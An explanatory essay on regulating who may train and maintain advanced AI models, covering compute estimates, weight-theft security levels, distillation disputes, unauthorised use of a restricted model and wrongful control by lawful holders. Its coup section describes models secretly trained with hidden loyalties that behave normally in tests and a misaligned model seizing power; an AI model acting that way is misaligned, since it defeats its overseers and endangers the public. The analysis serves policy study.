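# Regulating who may train and maintain advanced AI models, to prevent misuse

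## How an advanced model is trained, kept and changed

An advanced AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Companies produce the weights by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Once the file exists, it can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it.

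Some people think the main danger of advanced AI is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, and they worry most about someone stealing a model or wrongfully taking control of it. They think governments should decide who may train such models and who may then keep, change and run them. Others worry more about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that neither its developer nor its user intended. Rules written to prevent misuse may or may not do much to prevent misalignment.

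Laws in this area are recent. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists several examples. A US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report their largest training runs. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 place safety and transparency duties on the developers of the largest models. Judging such rules requires some knowledge of what happens to a model from the purchase of the chips to the model's deletion.

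### One model, step by step

The model to follow here is V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For the hardware, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is a useful companion, because Meta set out there in detail how it trained its 405-billion-parameter model. (A parameter is, near enough, one weight.)

To train an advanced model, a developer first needs chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that the first and largest stage of training requires tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in its own clusters. Other developers rent chips, so their models' weights are in someone else's data center throughout training.

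The next step is collecting data, when there is still no model to steal. Developers and the workers they hire gather text and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates, and can also remove passages that contain dangerous knowledge. DeepSeek ended up with more than 32 trillion tokens, each a word or a piece of one.

Then the developer starts pre-training. The program works through the data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors in its output. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular job.

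Training produces many copies of a model well before the run ends. In one configuration, Meta divided 16,384 chips into 128 groups of 128, and each group worked on its own share of the data and synchronised with the others after every step. Meta also saved the state of every chip at intervals to a storage system of some 7,500 servers, so that little work would be lost in a breakdown. Engineers want these saved states, called checkpoints, to be frequent. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training already spreads many copies of a model over many machines, which matters for security. The developer's engineers, whoever administers the storage, and the staff of any compute provider have access to them.

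After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. DeepSeek used its base model to train a separate expert for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding, agent work (tasks in which the model acts through software tools) and following instructions. Each expert trained first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a score rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. DeepSeek then trained one model to reproduce the behaviour of all the experts. The process produced a base model, a set of experts and the final product, all of them capable models worth stealing.

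That last step was an example of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. DeepSeek owned both models, but a person who can only send questions to a rival's model can also train on its answers, without access to its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from leading ones. Because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it can spread the abilities of the leading models but cannot by itself produce a more advanced one.

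Developers alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results satisfy them. Outside testers can test a good deal through an interface, without a copy of the model. Developers then build the model into a product, adding a chat window, web access and often a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. The filter is separate software, so someone who steals only the weights doesn't get it.

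After training a model, a developer can keep it for its own staff, and outsiders then know little about what it does. It can also host the model and sell access, so that customers send and receive text while the weights stay on the host's servers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. DeepSeek published V4's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and from then on it could not know who had a copy. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and the model's safeguards are easier to remove.

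After release, developers watch how people use the model, fine-tune it again, connect it to new databases and tighten its filters, all of which costs far less than a new pre-training run. Maintenance means everything people do with a model after its first training: storing and securing the weights, fine-tuning, updating safeguards, hosting, sharing and deleting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all of this as a single lifecycle that begins with the large pre-training run. If the same company later changes the model, the result still counts as the same model. The Commission concedes that techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to say where one model stops and another starts, and it has separate rules for changes made by a different company.

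Unlike the other steps, deletion is impossible to prove. Barnett argues that a developer can erase every copy it knows of and still have no way to show another government that none survives.

### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A short formula gives a good estimate:

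$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin, which *ScAn-Bench* (2026) spells out. Passing one token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward, to find out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many. Two plus four is six. (The full formula in *ScAn-Bench* has a further term that grows with the length of the passages in training; the short form drops it.)

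V4-Pro needs one adjustment. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only a part of its weights, 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion. For such models *N* is the number of active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) notes beside a table of estimates for open models. So:

$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

That figure is slightly below the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and it leaves out everything after pre-training. Mistakenly using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the calculation would make the result about 33 times too large.

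We can check the formula against Llama 3 because Meta published its own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the model's training data as 15 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵, about 4% lower. One can also estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run and the operations per second each actually achieves. Each of Meta's chips achieved about 400 trillion operations per second, so 16,384 of them would need roughly 67 days without a break to train the model. The European Commission accepts either method and asks for accuracy within 30%.

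The same arithmetic shows how little compute fine-tuning can take. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the formula to each stage separately. For fine-tuning on examples, *D* is the number of tokens in the examples times the number of passes through them. Fine-tuning V4-Pro on 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, three times over, would involve 15 million tokens and about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one part in two million of the pre-training run. At Meta's rate, that is three hours of work for a single chip, although a model of this size would have to be spread over many chips to fit. Reinforcement learning takes somewhat more compute per token, 10 operations per parameter instead of 6, because the model must first write the practice answers (2) and a reference copy must evaluate them (2) before the training step (6). The total depends mainly on how many practice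 answers the developer has the model write, and a big reinforcement-learning run can be expensive.

### Training compared with running

Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. It needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. One training run therefore takes as much computation as inference on three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For V4-Pro, that is 99 trillion tokens, or about 100 billion answers of a thousand tokens each.

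Barnett says a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but then runs on a single cluster of a few. He puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. V4-Pro is consistent with that figure, since DeepSeek stores most of its weights at four bits each, and 1.6 trillion weights at that size take up 0.8 terabytes. "A few" chips is perhaps a slight understatement, though the number is still far below 10,000. Holding one terabyte takes thirteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or seven newer chips with 144 gigabytes each, and running the model takes some additional memory.

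A company that serves millions of customers fills whole data centres with inference, but a person who wants to misuse a model needs only one working copy. The gap between the computation needed to train a model and to run it may narrow, since recent models gain ability by writing long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which moves computation from training to use. Barnett himself says that the sharp divide is specific to the current way of building AI.

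As long as training requires many chips in one place, it is much easier to regulate than the stages that follow. Rahman explains that developers prefer to keep their chips together because the chips must exchange data at enormous speed and because repairs are simpler. A site large enough for this draws so much power and covers so much ground that its owner cannot hide it from satellites or the grid operator. The training run lasts weeks or months. Because the developer has to reserve the chips in advance, the European Commission expects it to estimate the compute before the run starts. Few developers can afford such a run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the run is over, a government that wants to contain the model has to track a file and every small group of chips that could run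 it. Barnett concludes that preventing a dangerous model would be far cheaper than containing one, and therefore proposes prohibiting training above a set amount of compute.

Barnett and Rahman both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Barnett has a stake in that proposal, but the physical facts do not depend on anyone's politics. The argument has two weaknesses. First, developers are learning to train across scattered sites with ordinary internet connections, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, by 3-fold to 60-fold a year in the estimates that Barnett cites. The second weakness matters more for misuse. Training from scratch is the easy stage to monitor, but it is skipped both by someone who steals a trained model and by anyone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it for three chip-hours.

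### Where the law can act

Rules can attach to a model's life at six stages, and each brings different people within reach.

| Stage | What a rule can govern | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacture, sale, export and location | Chip makers, sellers, owners of data centres |
| Training | Whether a run may start, its size, how the developer conducts it | Developers and the providers that rent them compute |
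| Storage | Security of weights and checkpoints, who may open them, deletion | Developers and hosting companies |
| Modification | Fine-tuning, distillation, removal of safeguards | Anyone with a copy; for distillation, anyone with access to outputs |
| Release | Who outside the developer gets access, and whether by interface or download | Developers and sites that distribute weights |
| Use | What people ask of a model and do with its answers | Hosting companies and users |

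A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so the first row concerns a few firms, while the last concerns close to a billion people. A company that hosts a model can watch the requests and cut off a customer, but nobody is in a position to do this when an open-weight model runs on a private machine.

How much of this a government should regulate depends on whether deliberate misuse by people is the main risk from advanced AI. It also depends on the available legal options, which range from a duty to report a training run to an outright ban, and on how strict the rules would have to be to cover every way to obtain or use a dangerous model.

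## Theft, copying and unauthorised use

People use "stealing a model" to describe three different acts. A thief can take the weights, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, and an outsider can use a hosted model without permission. These acts differ in what the taker gains and in the developer's chances of undoing the damage.

| Act | What the taker gains | What the taker still needs | What the developer can do afterwards |
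|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the weights | The whole model, to run and change in private | Enough chips to run it | Nothing that gets every copy back |
| Distillation | Part of the model's ability, inside another model | A model to train and chips to train it on | Close the accounts, though the taker keeps the answers already collected |
| Unauthorised use | Outputs, for as long as the access lasts | Nothing more | End the access, though any harm already done remains |

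The acts also differ in how they affect the safeguards. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune away its refusals, whereas someone who uses a hosted model without permission usually still goes through the filters, and the developer can read the logs. A distilled model has no filters unless its maker adds them, but the maker can train it only on answers that the original model gave.

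Unauthorised use can lead to distillation, as when a company opens accounts under false names and then trains its own model on the answers it gets.

### Taking the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) asked 32 experts how attackers might steal a leading model and what would stop them. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers focused on weights because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, they estimated. They counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in 2024.

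The researchers identified 38 methods of attack in nine groups. Many are digital, such as exploiting flaws in software or tricking employees out of their passwords. Others involve suppliers, bribery, extortion or an armed break-in. The list also includes distillation, so RAND's idea of theft is wider than the one in the table above.

Nevo and colleagues estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company with basic security. They gave the most capable crime groups or insiders a 60–80% chance of making progress through bribery. For a military takeover, they put the chance at 20–40% for the top operations of the most capable states and below 20% for all other attackers. These figures are rounded summaries of expert opinion, and each applies to a single attempt. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance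 of success, has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND then defined five security levels (SLs), one for each class of attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access |
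| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | A hundred specialists, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Each of RAND's security levels (SLs) includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, a developer keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them and hires outside testers. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a developer at that level. SL3 adds two independent layers of security and requires staff to work with the weights through software that makes them hard to copy. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model.

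SL4 also includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave. A thief would need more than nine days to send V4-Pro's 0.8 terabytes through a connection limited to one megabyte per second. Answers to customers are text, which needs far less capacity, but the experts argued over whether such limits work and whether they would interfere with legitimate use.

According to RAND, no developer could achieve SL5 in 2024. The experts agreed about the lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 would keep anyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

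In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended these levels from weights to know-how. They write that the measures at the lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but this remark concerns know-how and isn't based on an inspection. Neither RAND study assigns a level to a named company, so it remains unclear how well any particular developer protected its weights in 2025 and 2026. The absence of a known theft would be weak evidence of good security. Many of the national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

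The probabilities from 2024 are also out of date. The experts gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave selected partners access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, relays Anthropic's report that the model can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. An amateur with a model like that may be much more dangerous than RAND's first class of attacker, although defenders can use the same model to find the flaws first.

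A thief can also steal the methods used to build a model without taking the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper "algorithmic insights". From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. These insights are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. But someone who steals only the insights still has to obtain chips and train a model.

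### Copying by distillation

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax conducted over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. All three wanted Claude's skill at multi-step reasoning or at coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

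Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says that the laboratories got access through resellers, who run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One reseller operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts comes to about 670 per account. Spread over a month, that would be 22 a day, which a programmer who relies on Claude could easily match. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected the average account. A limit of 100 would have forced the laboratories to use 160,000 accounts, and it would have cut off many honest customers. But Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, so a limit would have slowed Moonshot more than the others.

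RAND recommended limits per login as one of its SL3 measures. Anthropic's figures suggest these limits do little against an opponent who can get new accounts cheaply. They do even less against a small project, since two average accounts would supply the 1,000 examples that can be enough for fine-tuning. An effective limit has to apply to the person or company behind the accounts. Anthropic says it now looks for patterns across many accounts, checks some kinds of customers more strictly and shares technical clues with other developers.

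All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and other technical traces, and that industry partners corroborated some of its findings. It published its conclusions without the underlying records. It also competes with these laboratories and supports US controls on chip exports to China, and it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for those controls. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes a sceptical reception, with critics pointing out that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. When the article was written, Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three laboratories.

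Anthropic also argued that distillation is dangerous because the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That seems plausible, but Anthropic offered no measurements. A copy's danger would depend on which abilities its maker extracted and which safeguards the maker added.

The dispute intensified again in mid-July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop it. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between "multiple methods of access to avoid detection". He also alleged that the company had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. Chow (2026), in *Trump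 tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

Moonshot denied the accusations, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, a Romanian summary of a CNN report. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked them, pointing out that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 followed on July 15, which would have left Moonshot 15 days to train a frontier model (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone, because 15 days is hardly enough for pre-training. But Moonshot could still have used some of Fable's answers in a late, short round of fine-tuning, or used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

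Some evidence does fit with distillation. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, mentions a screenshot in which K3 calls itself Claude. It also cites a statistical analysis published by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which K3 did so in a significant share of its answers. But K3 could also have picked up the name from conversations with Claude that people had posted online. The same report says that Beijing had earlier called such complaints by American companies groundless.

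Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much distillation contributed to K3, if it contributed at all. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, which argues for a tougher American policy, concedes that the share of K3's advanced abilities that came from distillation rather than its developers' ingenuity is unknown. Better control of accounts would hold back a company like Moonshot if distillation supplied most of K3's ability, but if it supplied only a little, governments would have to rely on other measures, such as limiting access to chips.

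American officials called the practice "stealing", though Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation, which makes smaller and cheaper models, from covert distillation on an industrial scale. Several AI experts quoted by Shen objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. "Copying" is the better word, because Anthropic still had everything it had before. Its February complaint was about violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It is a separate question whether a court would also find a violation of intellectual property law.

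### Using a model without permission

Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous. It gave access only to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could test and secure their own systems. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents it had seen.

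SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes how a group reportedly gained access to the model. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had a valid login. The group used this login and details from a data breach at another company to find where the model was hosted. A source said the group stayed away from hacking tasks, reportedly to avoid detection, and had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

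Anthropic confirmed much less. It told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Cal-CSIC says that by April 28 Anthropic was reporting that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control. The bulletin also cites press reports that three people were involved. Anthropic does not seem to have confirmed how they got in, what they did with the model or whether they used any other models.

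The reports describe people using the model and do not mention a copy of the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the use by revoking access, which would not have worked if the contractor had held a copy of the weights and the group had taken it. Still, the group used a restricted model for at least a week, and someone with worse intentions could have done a lot of harm in that time. The head of one security company told SiliconANGLE that the breach had not required a sophisticated attack. A developer that shares a model with dozens of partners depends on the security of all of them and of their contractors.

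### Three hard cases

Keeping a copy of the weights after resigning should count as theft, even if the employee had permission to work with them. Nobody has broken in, and a lawyer might call it breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets, but the former employee has the whole model and the company cannot be sure of recovering every copy. Nevo and colleagues also treat this as theft, and they place insiders in the same class as crime syndicates. If the employee keeps only a working password, it is unauthorised use, which the company can end quickly. If the employee leaves with only what they remember, the company has lost some of its know-how.

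A customer who breaks the terms of use is harder to classify. Suppose someone pays for an ordinary account under his own name and asks for help with fraud. He has permission to use the model, but not for this. Like an intruder, he gains outputs for as long as the account lasts, and the developer can close it. By the test of gain and reversibility, this is unauthorised use. Security against intruders doesn't help, because the developer gave him access. RAND's study excluded this misuse of legitimate access. To catch him, the developer has to monitor what customers ask for. If he instead collects the answers to train a rival model, he is distilling, and he keeps the answers he already has after the developer closes his account.

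A government that seizes a model gains everything a thief would, and more if it takes the servers and leaves the developer without a copy. The seizure may also be lawful, since the government can write the law that permits it. A lawful seizure is not theft, but the developer is no better able to undo it. The security levels are of limited use here because RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to copy the weights in secret, and warned that weights would be much harder to protect from a state operating on its own soil. What the government does with the model once it lawfully holds it matters more, and is a question of wrongful control.

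### What a licence to train could affect

Of theft, distillation and unauthorised use, only distillation involves training, so only the distiller might need a training licence. Intruders like those who used Mythos don't train anything, and neither does a thief who runs stolen weights unchanged. A government could still act on the victims of theft and intrusion by licensing only developers who protect their weights and vet their contractors, but this would in effect be a security rule.

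Even for distillation, a licence requirement based on training compute would miss most of the activity that matters. Fine-tuning a model like V4-Pro on all 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's account, assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange and three passes over the data, would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula. That is roughly one 140th of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A licensing authority would have a better chance of catching distillation if it looked at the large pre-training run that produced the base model and required the developer to show where any later training data came from. But a developer who starts from an open-weight model can skip that run, and a developer in Beijing doesn't need a US licence unless it depends on chips that the United States can withhold.

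## Wrongful control by those who lawfully hold a model

Passwords, encryption and isolated networks can keep out people who have no permission to use a model, but they do little to stop misuse by people who have it. A developer's managers decide how to use a model, some of its engineers can access the weights, and an army may run a copy on its own servers. Any of them could use the model illegitimately without breaking in.

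Wrongful control is the use of a model for illegitimate ends by people who lawfully hold it or have authority over it. Their control is wrongful when they exceed the authority others gave them, or use the model to get rid of those who could take that authority back. This test looks at the source of their authority and not just at legality, because some of these people can change the law.

### Four kinds of holder

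A chief executive has authority over her company's model as a product, so she may raise its price, turn away customers or shut it down, even if others object. But she has no authority over voters or other companies, so her control is wrongful if she uses the model to deceive voters or break into companies' networks. Board approval would not change this, because the board has no authority over those voters or companies either.

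Wrongful control by a small group of staff can begin earlier, when they secretly use the company's model, for example to trade on customers' secrets. But staff can disobey their employer without taking wrongful control of anything, as when engineers refuse to help their chief executive rig an election.

A head of government has much wider authority, and may use AI to collect taxes or plan a war that half the country opposes. Her control becomes wrongful when she uses the model to escape the people who can overrule or remove her, for instance by tracking opposition politicians. The tracking is still wrongful if she first persuades the legislature to legalise it. This test is vaguer than a legal one, and people will disagree about borderline cases.

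An army gets its authority from the civilian government, so generals who use a model against that government control the model wrongfully. If the civilian leader orders the army to close the parliament, obeying is wrongful too. Human soldiers can refuse such an order, but AI could make their refusal irrelevant.

### How AI could enable a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that a would-be dictator needs many people, including soldiers to seize the capital and officials to run the country afterwards, and the coup may fail if enough of them refuse. AI that did these jobs better than people would remove that obstacle, even in an established democracy. The paper identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to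 the most advanced capabilities. Davidson also discussed the paper's argument in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

Heads of government and military commanders are the most likely to acquire an AI workforce loyal to them. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally rather than the law, and each replacement may look like an efficiency measure. Once the systems control enough of the weapons and administration, he can order them to ignore an election result without needing any human subordinate to agree.

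Hidden loyalties would come from inside a developer, where a chief executive or a few engineers would train a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Armies and ministries would buy the models and build them into their own systems, including autonomous weapons, and the conspirators would wait to take over until these systems were widespread enough.

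If AI does most of the research that improves AI, one project could pull far ahead of all others, and only insiders could use its newest model. The project's leaders, or the officials who supervise it, could use the model to plan strategy, persuade people, hack computers and design weapons, building up power until a coup became possible. They could do this even if no one had secretly trained the model to be loyal to them.

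Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules under which their models refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own leaders, seize power. They also want developers to have their models audited for hidden loyalties, guard against tampering by insiders, and share information and access with several independent parties. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty cannot spread through the whole army. They advise against merging all development into one central project unless other risks make that necessary.

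These scenarios all depend on AI that does not exist yet, since nobody in 2026 can run an army or a ministry without people. Exclusive access is the closest to present conditions. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was a mild example, although taking over a country would require far more than the ability to find software flaws.

The plotter also has to trust the AI. Someone planning a coup can't ask many people to check the systems that will carry it out, so a misaligned model would have an unusually good opportunity to seize power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter but not a reckless one. Measures against this kind of misuse therefore also provide some protection against misalignment.

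Refusals can help prevent misuse even by a chief executive who can order a version of the model without them. If the ordinary version refuses reliably, she has to ask for the other one, and the company can require several people to approve her request.

A more serious limitation is that leaders can do great harm without a coup. A government can use AI to watch dissidents without a hidden loyalty or a secret model, because officials can do it as part of their normal jobs. A developer's internal safeguards don't help much if the government is the customer or takes over the developer, and moving the developer abroad only puts it under a different government.

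### Anthropic and the US defence department

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in January 2026 that called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies. He was already arguing with the US government about two such limits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

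The Defense Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

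On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. As Lin remarked, the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which allows the government to bar its contractors from using Claude.

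Hegseth relied on two statutes, and two courts reached different results. On August 27 Lin ruled against the government on the first, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. That statute covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not require hostile intent, but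 the dissenting judge thought the statute did.

Both rulings stand for now. Contractors must still follow the designation that the appeals court upheld, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided on the request by early December.

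The department holds that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). On November 20 Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that a supplier is a risk to the department's supply chain if its terms rule out what the department needs. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him complaining of bans on battlefield management and weapons development, which go well beyond the two limits in Lin's account.

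Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it switch to another supplier. He claimed only the right to withhold Claude from two uses. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

The practical disagreement may have been small. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a department spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If the disagreement was small, the department was fighting mainly for the right to decide for itself.

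Both sides feared wrongful control. The department feared that an unelected company could restrain the army, and Anthropic feared a government that would stay within the law but escape the limits citizens expect of it. An army shouldn't depend on a supplier that can interfere with its operations, but the evidence that Anthropic could do so was thin. The company couldn't see how the department used Claude or enforce its limits technically. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, although the appeals court still thought the company could influence the model through training and updates.

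The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused requests. In the case Lin describes, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Still, Anthropic's terms were a poor safeguard. One executive could have dropped them, nobody outside the department could check whether it obeyed them, and the department could buy from someone else. The demand for "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as far as the law does. If existing law doesn't cover AI surveillance, a new statute would be better than a contract, because it would bind the department whichever model it bought.

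### Fewer holders and more power for each

If governments allow only a few companies to train advanced models, thieves have fewer targets. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 64% with twenty holders (1 − 0.95²⁰) and about 14% with three. A few large companies could probably also afford better security than twenty smaller ones.

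Having more holders affects the risk of wrongful control in two opposing ways. Twenty holders include more people who might abuse a model than three do, but the other nineteen can use their own models to find and repair the software flaws an abuser would exploit, or to expose a propaganda campaign. With a sole holder, there is no such check. The size of the abuser's lead matters at least as much as the number of holders, since nineteen rivals are little help if they are all two years behind. Rival models also don't help much against something like an engineered virus, if defence is far harder than attack.

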